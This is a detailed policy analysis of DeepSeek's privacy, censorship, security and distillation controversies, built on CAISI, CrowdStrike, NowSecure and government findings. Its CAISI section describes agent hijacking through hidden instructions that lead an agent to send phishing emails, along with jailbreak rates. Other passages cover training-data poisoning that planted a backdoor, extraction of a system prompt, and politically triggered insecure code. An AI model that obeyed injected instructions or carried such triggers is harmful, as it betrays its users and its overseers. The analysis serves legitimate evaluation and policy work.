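### What the service collects

DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on February 10, lists users' inputs, account details, device and network data, and location data among the information the company collects. DeepSeek uses the inputs to train its models, among other purposes. It tells users not to enter sensitive personal data, but an official who pastes in a draft memo to fix the grammar still sends the memo to the company.

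NowSecure, which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran the iPhone app on real devices, recorded its network traffic and used reverse-engineering tools to see how it encrypted data (NowSecure, 2025). The app had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending unencrypted data, and it sent some device data without encryption, such as the phone's language and operating system. It also used an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the app's code. The researchers recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, although a thief would generally need the unlocked phone to do the same.

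In its summary, the company warns that the app exposes "prompt data", but its list of the addresses the app contacted shows the chats traveling over encrypted connections. The unencrypted addresses belong to a service that profiles devices. Someone eavesdropping on airport wifi would probably have learned about the phone without being able to read the chats.

Device data can still make a prompt more revealing. NowSecure gave the hypothetical example of two people who ask which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. One seems to be a student writing a paper, while the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, and looks like a good target for espionage. Collecting technical details to identify a device or its owner is called fingerprinting. Hoog of NowSecure told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that some of the app's practices were "on the edge of advanced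 device fingerprinting".

But NowSecure acknowledged that many apps collect such data and that anyone can easily buy it, so a foreign intelligence agency would not need DeepSeek to profile American phones. Users' prompts are a better reason for concern, because an agency can't readily buy them elsewhere.

Some officials cited a kind of data collection that may never have happened. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Oregon's ban cited DeepSeek's harvesting of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", and that South Korea's intelligence service made a similar accusation. The phrase came from DeepSeek's privacy policy. DeepSeek later told South Korean investigators that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data in any country, and it removed the clause. No independent test seems to have settled whether DeepSeek collected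 the data, but the clause is weak evidence that it did.

The cloud security company Wiz mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, 2025, with users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found it first. The lapse is a good reason to distrust DeepSeek's security, since any government's hackers could have read the chats, but it does not show that the company gives data to Beijing.

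### Where the data goes

DeepSeek states in its policy that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China". Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) had similar wording. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that the data goes directly from the user to China, without passing through a local subsidiary that might withhold it.

It is harder to tell who else receives the data. The best evidence comes from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which could question the company and ask for its records. In April 2025, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). One recipient, Beijing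 Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the full text of users' prompts.

DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine is legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped it improve security and the app's interface. The commission answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts. NowSecure had separately observed the iPhone app sending device data to the same cloud platform.

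| What the commission found | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| Prompts went to Volcano Engine without consent | Blocked new transfers from April 10, 2025 |
| Users could not keep their prompts out of AI training | Added an opt-out on March 17 |
| The privacy policy was only in Chinese and English, and lacked required details | Submitted a Korean version on March 28 |
| The service barred children under 14 but did not check ages | Added an age check during the inspection |
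| The service had security vulnerabilities | Fixed them during the inspection |

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* says the transfers ended on March 10, but the other accounts say April 10. The commission also told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek had suspended new downloads in South Korea on February 15 and resumed them on April 28. Christakis and Raj say it had fully accepted the recommendations by then, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it had accepted them only in part. The case closed in November 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

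Korean users therefore got some protection. DeepSeek does not appear to have said whether it also stopped sending American users' prompts to Volcano Engine. It may also have fixed some of the flaws NowSecure found, because Korea JoongAng Daily reported that DeepSeek had dealt with several flaws that foreign media had criticized. Nobody seems to have published a full retest of the iPhone app.

The evidence about state-owned China Mobile is weaker. According to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*, Feroot, the security company whose finding the Select Committee used, decoded a deliberately scrambled script on DeepSeek's web login page, partly with AI software. The script contained links to CMPassport.com, China Mobile's online registry. *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reported that Serge Egelman of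 the University of California, Berkeley, and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary then checked the finding for the Associated Press and confirmed that the links were there.

Feroot and the academics saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but neither examined the mobile app. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe that the code was accidental. It may well be deliberate but have an ordinary purpose. The links in the code point to China Mobile's identity verification systems, and Reardon thought the code probably activates for some users or some ways of logging in. A Chinese company would have an obvious reason to let China Mobile's subscribers log in with their phone numbers. DeepSeek did not respond to the Associated Press, and no public follow-up seems to show whether it has removed the code.

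### What Chinese law allows

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the intelligence agencies in accordance with the law, in the translation a Canadian parliamentary committee member read out (openparliament.ca). It also requires them to protect the secrets of intelligence work. Article 14 allows officials to ask companies for help, and Article 16 allows them to question people and "read or collect relevant files", according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

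*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, a Lawfare analysis reprinted by WITA, interprets the law broadly because the law defines intelligence work to include protecting almost any national interest, even economic development. The law also lets the authorities detain people who "obstruct" that work. The analysis points out that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. A manager who refused a request therefore could not be sure of avoiding punishment.

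Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has argued in the Financial Times for a narrower reading, saying that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and that Western fears of party influence over Chinese companies are overblown. The law's text partly supports this view, since the duty to cooperate applies only "in accordance with" the law and the agencies must stay within their powers. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) rejects the defense, citing a violent history of Chinese campaigns that called on ordinary citizens to guard against vaguely defined threats.

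The disagreement depends on whether anyone could enforce the limits. A company that thought a request was unlawful would need a court willing to rule against the intelligence services, and Chinese courts work under the party's leadership. A foreign government is therefore safer assuming the broad reading, even if Gu is right about the wording.

People also dispute how far the law reaches outside China, but this matters less for DeepSeek than it did for TikTok. DeepSeek keeps Americans' data in China, where Article 16 plainly applies, while TikTok could argue that it would keep the data in the United States, away from Chinese officials. Like most American companies, DeepSeek also reserves the right in its policy to share personal data with public authorities.

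The risk depends more on where the data is stored than on the company's nationality. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws give the Chinese government wider legal grounds for "accessing and controlling data held by U.S. firms in China". An American chatbot that stored its users' prompts in China would therefore raise much the same problem.

### Whether the state has taken the data

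The most serious accusation came in June 2025 from a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue. The official also said that the company shares user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries the full Reuters story, which gives no evidence for the claim about user data.

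The official did say that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations. Reuters could not verify this. Even if it is true, it concerns the military's use of DeepSeek and is not evidence of what happens to Americans' chats. The phrase "user information and statistics" is also vague, and could mean the conversations of foreign officials or a count of the app's users in each province.

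Politicians have since repeated the claim without adding evidence. On August 1, 2025, senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek's security, quoting the anonymous official's words from press reports (U.S. Senate, 2025). Representative Josh Gottheimer had made a stronger claim that February when he introduced his device ban. He said "we have deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data, according to Christakis and Raj. He does not appear to have published that evidence, and the Select Committee's report two months later gave no example of such theft.

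In April 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to the South Korean findings by saying that China does not require companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek faces South Korean scrutiny over unauthorised data transfers*. A demand under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China, so this denial could be true even if the intelligence services were reading DeepSeek's logs. Neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry responded to Reuters in June, and DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices.

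An anonymous official and several politicians have claimed that DeepSeek exposes users' data to the Chinese government, but the public record contains no leaked demand for data, no recorded transfer to a Chinese agency and no named person whose chats reached one. The South Korean commission found that prompts were sent to a ByteDance affiliate, but reported no transfer to the Chinese state.

This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because such access would be hard to detect. Outside researchers can't see who reads prompts once they are on a server in China, and Chinese law requires anyone who helps the intelligence services to keep it secret.

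There is also good reason to think China's intelligence services would want the data. In late 2024, investigators discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom US officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into American internet providers. A government willing to hack those companies for Americans' communications would presumably also be interested in American officials' prompts, which it could request from DeepSeek.

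An agency deciding what to allow on its phones can reasonably act on that possibility, since it loses little by blocking DeepSeek and could not undo the damage if a sensitive prompt reached the wrong people. Some foreign authorities have reasoned similarly. The Czech cybersecurity agency cited the intelligence law and the "unverifiable handling of data", according to Christakis and Raj. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The commissioner put the burden of proof on DeepSeek, which had not provided "convincing evidence" that users' data had adequate protection in China. Christakis and Raj doubt that the commissioner relied on the right part of European privacy law, because DeepSeek collects the data directly and European guidelines do not count this as a "transfer", but they think DeepSeek may have other duties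 under that law. Apple and Google left the app in their German stores.

The same reasoning does not justify telling the public that DeepSeek spies on its users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept closer to the evidence when it warned that data entered into DeepSeek goes to China and falls under Chinese law, but said that using DeepSeek was a "personal choice" for the public.

### American apps and self-hosted copies

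The objection that American chatbots collect users' data too is largely correct. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* finds that OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar practices and differ mainly in where the data ends up. Nam Seok, who led the South Korean inquiry, noted that ChatGPT also transfers data abroad, and faulted DeepSeek for not telling users or asking their permission.

The objection is a strong argument against the claim that DeepSeek collects an unusual amount of data, but a weak one against banning it from US government devices, because an agency has far less to fear from a company that its own government can regulate and sue. Other countries have to worry about both American and Chinese companies. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

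The argument about data doesn't apply to people who host their own copy of DeepSeek, because they "won't be talking with its servers", as BGR put it. NowSecure, whose findings Homeland Security cited in its order, suggested replacing the app with a self-hosted copy or a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. India's technology minister said the country could host DeepSeek on Indian servers after security checks.

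An agency needs to find out where a product's model runs. A developer can build an app under another name that connects to DeepSeek's programming interface, and prompts typed into it still go to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover the data that such an app collects from its users, and refers them to the developer's policy. Another developer's app may look identical but run the downloaded weights in an American data center and send nothing to China. Any case for banning that second app has to be based on the model itself.

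## Whether DeepSeek's models are a risk when run on American servers

A self-hosted DeepSeek model sends no prompts to China, but it could still be risky. It might give politically altered answers, be easy for outsiders to misuse or hijack, or contain something malicious that DeepSeek hid in it. Researchers have good evidence of altered answers and weak security, but nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek hid anything malicious.

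### The source of the 85 percent figure

The House Select Committee on China took its 85 percent figure on censorship from a January 2025 test by promptfoo. According to Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, promptfoo wrote questions on subjects it expected China to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and Xi Jinping, and then generated more automatically. The set had 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each subject.

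Promptfoo sent the prompts to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that relays prompts to models on other companies' servers. R1 usually reasons before it answers, but it answered many of them with a stock patriotic statement and no reasoning. Promptfoo therefore counted every answer without reasoning as censored, for a total of 1,156, or 85 percent.

The figure is thus a share of prompts that promptfoo chose because it expected censorship. Webster writes that the prompts R1 did answer were generally not specific enough to China. A list more specific to China would probably have produced a higher figure, and an ordinary user's questions a far lower one. Some prompts asked how to do things, such as get around media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Promptfoo had not yet run the same test on American models, which might have refused a few of these prompts too.

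The result was also somewhat unstable. The Ars Technica article *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes R1 giving a detailed answer to a prompt that promptfoo had recorded as refused.

The majority's press release applied the figure to all of DeepSeek's responses, although promptfoo's test covered only 1,360 selected prompts. The release also said "more than 85%", which the test does not support. Newspapers printed other versions of the claim. Taipei Times (2025) wrote "up to 85 percent of responses", and Taiwan News wrote that DeepSeek suppresses more than 85 percent of Taiwan-related content.

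Promptfoo counted stock replies, which doesn't show how often DeepSeek slants the answers it does give. *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* (Wang, Sadeghi and Lin, 2025) reports that the hosted chatbot advanced Beijing's position in 60 percent of its responses to prompts about Chinese, Russian and Iranian false claims. That figure also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found lower rates for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The model echoed Communist Party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. Such slant is less common than the 85 percent figure suggests, but it is harder for a reader to notice than a refusal.

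### Hosted, downloaded and retrained versions

DeepSeek's hosted service has a filter outside the model. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that R1 would start writing an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and suggest another topic. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a list of Chinese Nobel laureates that vanished as soon as the chatbot began writing the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the peace prize.

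That filter does not come with the downloaded weights, so a self-hosted copy can finish some answers that the app would erase. But the model itself is also censored. *R1dacted* (2025) calls this "local censorship," which it defines as refusals, slanted answers or false statements that are specific to one model and reflect the positions of its developer or affiliated institutions. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the full R1 model, tested without any outside filter, refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases. It would plan the program in detail in its reasoning and then reply only that it couldn't help.

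The model often contains the facts it leaves out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, but sometimes answer correctly. This helps explain why promptfoo could easily get past R1's refusals, for example by asking for a work of fiction or setting the question in another country. Webster speculated that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

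Censorship can also vary by language. CAISI has scored models by the share of the party's talking points that their answers agree with. In December 2025 it called R1-0528, an update of R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored roughly 26 percent in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English. An agency that tested a model like Kimi only in English could miss censorship that would affect its translators.

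Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, other companies can retrain the models to remove the refusals. JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, an anonymous blog post, gives the example of DeepSeek R1 Slim, Multiverse Computing's compressed version of R1, and warns that such a model may discuss Tiananmen freely but still lean toward certain narratives. This is plausible because refusals are easier to find and remove than slant.

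Webster told The Washington Times (2025) that all AI models have hidden constraints reflecting their creators' priorities, though DeepSeek was an extreme case. *Hawkish AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises national security organizations to keep testing the models they use and to adjust them with material chosen by experts.

### CAISI's tests of hijacking and misuse

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published its main evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study leading Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves, Ticong reports, so the results apply to self-hosted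 copies.

The tests most relevant to an agency are those for *agent hijacking*. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running programs. An attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a message or a website. In one task that CAISI had designed earlier, the hidden instructions are to email everyone the user has a meeting with. Each email includes a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes but that the attacker could control.

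Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

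CAISI also tested *jailbreaking*, or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes AI models without the usual safeguards and so has an interest in the subject, but some of the criticisms are fair. One is that NIST warned about national security without distinguishing DeepSeek's hosted service from copies that people run themselves. This criticism applies more to the announcement than to the tests, since CAISI had run the weights itself. CAISI also looked for Chinese bias in American models but not for American bias.

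CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, contrary to Hartford's claim. But it did not include Llama or Mistral, and NIST's announcement gives no separate security scores for gpt-oss. This makes it hard to tell from the announcement how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek and how much from comparing an open model with closed ones.

Hartford also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot repeat them. The usual defense of private tests is that a developer can inflate a model's score on a public test by training on it, deliberately or by accident. Both points are right, and CAISI has partly met the objection by publishing its additions to AgentDojo, a framework for testing how well AI agents resist hijacking.

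CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a newer study of another Chinese open-weight model, used DeepSeek V4 for comparison. In the security tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American developers run around their models but added none to the Chinese models. CAISI explained that this matches how people would run the Chinese models themselves. This is a reasonable way to compare the products an agency could choose between, but it does not show which model is safer without filters, and an agency could add filters of its own.

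None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models, though less so than the closed American ones. Chinese and open-weight models are therefore not necessarily easy to hijack, and an agency has reason to test each model separately. CAISI also noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

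### The capability gap

In the 2025 evaluation, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and V3.1 scored 40 percent, according to results that CAISI republished in its Kimi evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent and V3.1 scored 89 percent. V3.1 also beat the open-weight gpt-oss in software engineering, 54.8 percent to 42.6 percent. An agency that needed a downloadable model for programming might have had good reason to prefer DeepSeek.

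In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI combined results from different benchmarks using a method from exam grading. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then scaled the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task.

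| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with models released two months earlier. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference between these results and CAISI's, since V4 does well in mathematics and science but poorly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, rather than picking ones on which V4 did badly.

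The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's view that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, because an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows the gap staying roughly constant. CAISI's later results don't suggest rapid widening either. In July it rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to an American model from the previous December.

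CAISI's finding on cost changed more. In 2025, GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's V4 report has no results on security or censorship, and CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of V4.1-Flash.

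Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results could support that claim, but the capability gap can't. Solving fewer problems makes a model less useful, so users would lose less from a ban, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether political words in a prompt change the quality of R1's code. It wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the instructions that came before them, adding irrelevant phrases such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy when checked against a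 human's ratings of 85 answers.

Without an added phrase in its instructions, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers. Lawfare noted that a Western open-source model did so 16 percent of the time, so R1 was not unusually bad. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, which CrowdStrike described as an increase of almost 50 percent.

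CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings with only 250 prompts each, so a few would look bad by chance, and the Tibet result alone is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. In a follow-up test, R1 built a web app for Uyghurs without a working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, while a similar site for a football fan club had milder ones.

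A smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed much the same bias, often more strongly. Distillation can therefore pass this bias to a product that contains none of R1's weights.

CrowdStrike could not determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested *emergent misalignment* as a possible explanation, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area has unintended effects in others. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party's line, R1 may have learned to associate these groups with bad things in general, and produced worse work when a prompt mentioned them.

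### Whether anyone has found a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model and a particular trigger switches on. CrowdStrike's finding resembles one, since certain words make R1's code less secure, but it would be an odd form of sabotage. Most of the code was no worse than usual even with those words, which concern groups that China represses. Someone who wanted to harm the United States would more likely have targeted American agencies and companies. CrowdStrike tested wordings for both but names neither as a clear trigger.

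No one appears to have found a planted backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. Hartford emphasizes that CAISI's 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of one, and he invites doubters to run a model and see that it sends nothing over the network. That is a good test of whether the model secretly sends data to China, but it would not catch a model that writes weak encryption when a prompt names a certain agency, or an agent that misuses the email account its owner has connected to it.

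Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so the absence of a known backdoor is only partly reassuring. CrowdStrike published its study ten months after R1's release, and it had looked for political bias because that was fairly easy to anticipate. A deliberate backdoor could have a trigger that nobody would guess. American models could have backdoors too, but a US agency has more reason to worry about a developer that must obey a rival government.

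### Which uses to restrict

| Evidence | Uses it supports restricting | Uses it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Censored or slanted answers | Analysis, translation and public information about China | Mathematics and most programming |
| Hijacking | Agents that read outside messages and can send email or run programs | A chatbot that can't take actions |
| Jailbreaking | Chatbots open to the public | Tools for trusted staff |
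| Insecure code after political prompts | Code for groups that China represses, and critical code that nobody reviews | Code that people review and test |
| The possibility of an undiscovered backdoor | Weapons, classified networks and critical infrastructure | Research on an isolated machine |

The hijacking results support the strongest restrictions, because CAISI measured a large difference and a single hijacked agent could do real damage. An agency could reasonably bar DeepSeek's models from working as agents until a newer one passes the same tests. The risk of a backdoor is more speculative, but a backdoor in a weapons system could do so much harm that an agency shouldn't need proof before ruling the models out.

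A ban on every self-hosted copy goes further than this evidence justifies. It would cover a researcher who uses an offline model to solve equations, and even the government's own testers. A full ban is easier to administer than a rule for each use, and most staff would lose little because they can use a better American model. An agency that has to work offline would lose more, because it cannot download the leading closed models, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

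## Accusations that DeepSeek copied US models and evaded chip controls

American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek of copying American models and of using Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. Both accusations concern how DeepSeek built its models and have little bearing on whether officials can safely use them. Even if both were true, prompts typed into the app would be no more exposed, and a copy of a model on an isolated server would behave the same way.

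The charges appear in the case for bans partly because the House Select Committee on China put them in the same report as its findings on user data and censorship. They also affect how far to trust DeepSeek's assurances, since a company that used false names to get its training data might also lie about privacy. The principle that the government should not pay for stolen technology, which some people would also cite, is sound but has little force here because DeepSeek gives its models away. Homeland Security did not list copying among the risks in its 2026 order.

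### The first claims of copying

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation shortly after DeepSeek released R1, according to Taipei Times (2026). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had noticed suspicious activity in 2024 from accounts it thought were tied to DeepSeek, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", as Just Security recounts. None of them appears to have published that evidence at the time.

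Outsiders looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. V3, the model underlying R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that researchers at the security company Wallarm tricked DeepSeek's chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, which they thought hinted at knowledge transferred from OpenAI's models. These signs are weak because a model's statements about its own training are unreliable, and by 2024 the web was full of text written by ChatGPT.

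Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, treats V3 calling itself ChatGPT as a sign of large-scale copying. The same testimony also reports that a Western researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then collected as training data. This gave R1 a backdoor, a hidden trigger that let the researcher bypass its safeguards. If a little planted text could do that, ordinary web pages could well have taught V3 to call itself ChatGPT without large-scale copying.

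OpenAI was more specific in its 2025 written statement to the committee. It accused DeepSeek's staff of bypassing its safeguards and wrote that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled its own models'. According to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek, rather than an American company, had been the first to release a model replicating its "o-series" reasoning models. DeepSeek could have been first because it copied or because it was good at the work. The claims about employees' accounts are better evidence, because OpenAI could check them against its own records.

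### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on February 12, 2026, alleging that DeepSeek's employees had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions and that the company had relied on unauthorized resellers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI said an internal review "suggests" the link to employees, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* notes. It made a weaker claim about other Chinese developers and some university laboratories, writing only that their activity would be "highly beneficial" for building competing models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said without qualification that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to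 build DeepSeek". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Eleven days later, Anthropic gave the first detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
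|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safer versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, although much of the coverage led with its name. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a training stage that used about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could still make a significant difference to a model. But Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's requests or name the model they helped train, so its account cannot show how DeepSeek made R1.

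Besides collecting answers to imitate, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against set criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward a model during training. Anthropic also saw requests for Claude to rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders so that they would pass censorship, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, account data, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and wrote that it had traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. That is much better evidence than similar phrasing. However, Anthropic kept the underlying records private. It also competes with DeepSeek and favors the export controls that such accusations help justify.

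The White House took up the accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, told the heads of federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

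### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and called distillation the "critical core" of their AI work. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. The advisory's section on DeepSeek gives no count of the company's exchanges with US models.

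The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models' release dates do not fit that account. At least eight, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August or September, after even the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept both names for some time. In that case, most of the list concerns the updates, and only the older GPT-4 models could have contributed to the original R1 that alarmed Washington.

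The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled and the obvious source of the reasoning that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting. The advisory therefore supports the general charge that DeepSeek copied US models but does not confirm OpenAI's specific accusation. The Moonshot entry has a different problem, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt.

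These agencies do not sell chatbots, so their agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic adds some support to the accusations, but it is not fully independent. The agencies describe MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already published in February, and they may have taken much else from the companies.

They also wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they inferred this and presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

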